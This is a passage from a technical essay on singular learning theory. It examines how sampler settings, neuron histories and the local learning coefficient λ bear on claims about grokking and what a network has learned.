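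*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) illustrates how the sampler's settings limit what such a study can detect. It estimates the coefficient during grokking in a small network with a smooth activation, also trained on addition modulo 53. The sampler multiplies the loss by nβ = 2 and uses a pull of γ = 5. By the earlier formula, a direction then needs a curvature of 2.5 to contribute half of its true share. The network trains on about 1,124 examples, which is 40% of the 2,809 sums. For that many examples, the usual choice β = 1/log n would give an nβ of about 160 and reduce the required curvature to 0.03. When the required curvature is 2.5, a neuron that makes a small but real contribution to the output can look idle. The study also uses only one random seed, so its results could be due to an accident of initialisation.

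A useful control for all these studies would be a run in which the network never generalises, for instance because it has too few training examples. If the estimate changes just as much in that run, its change during grokking is not specific to the new solution.

### What counts as learned

λ depends on the weights, the loss and the data distribution. It does not depend on how training arrived at those weights. "Learned", on the other hand, is a claim about exactly that history. If two runs end at the same weights, one because training shut down a redundant neuron and the other because the neuron never worked, they have the same λ.

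For a ReLU neuron with ten inputs, a bias and one outgoing weight, the earlier formulas give a contribution to λ of 5.5 when the neuron is in use, 0.5 when its outgoing weight is zero but it still activates, and 0 when it is dead.

| History of the neuron | Its contribution to λ | Did the network learn something? |
|---|---|---|
| Training finds a solution that doesn't need it and sets its outgoing weight to zero | 5.5, then 0.5 | Yes, a smaller solution |
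| A large early step moves its crease outside the data, and the other neurons adjust | 5.5, then 0 | Not from the drop itself |
| It is dead from initialisation, while the same neuron works in another run | 0, against 5.5 in the other run | No |
| It has a zero outgoing weight, and its crease later drifts outside the data | 0.5, then 0 | No, the function is unchanged |

In the first two rows, the loss may end at the same value, and the drops differ by only 0.5. No sampler would reliably distinguish the two drops in a network with a coefficient in the hundreds.

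Some of these histories are easy to check, for instance by recording which neurons switch on at initialisation. One can also estimate a coefficient for the untrained network by replacing the targets as Furman and Lau do. If the low contribution is already there, training didn't produce it. A neuron that dies later is harder to classify, although accidental deaths are unlikely to recur at the same stage in most seeds.

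Someone who shares Murfet's view can answer that an unused neuron is a feature of the solution, no matter how it came to be unused. On this view, a network with 80 working neurons is a smaller solution than one with 100, so its λ should be lower.

That answer is strong because all the theory's results about λ hold regardless of what caused the degeneracy. Furman and Lau interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify weights with half the excess loss, once that loss is already small. An idle neuron reduces that number whether it became idle by accident or by design. The cause doesn't matter for generalisation either. For a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the posterior, the expected error beyond the best achievable is about λ/n. In the earlier example, leaving 20 of 100 neurons unused lowered λ from 500 to 410. With 60,000 samples, that lowers the expected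 error by about 0.0015, provided the posterior stays near the solution in question.

But this answer only justifies using λ to measure how precisely the data constrain the weights. It doesn't support the stronger claim that a change in λ is evidence of a particular mechanism. Two networks with 80 working neurons can have the same coefficient even if one has memorised a table and the other follows a general rule. The direction of the change doesn't identify a mechanism either. λ̂ rose as the deep linear networks learned their target, and fell as the squaring networks began to generalise. In the transformer, Wang and colleagues connected changes in both directions to changes in what the heads do, but they needed ablations and altered signals to do so.
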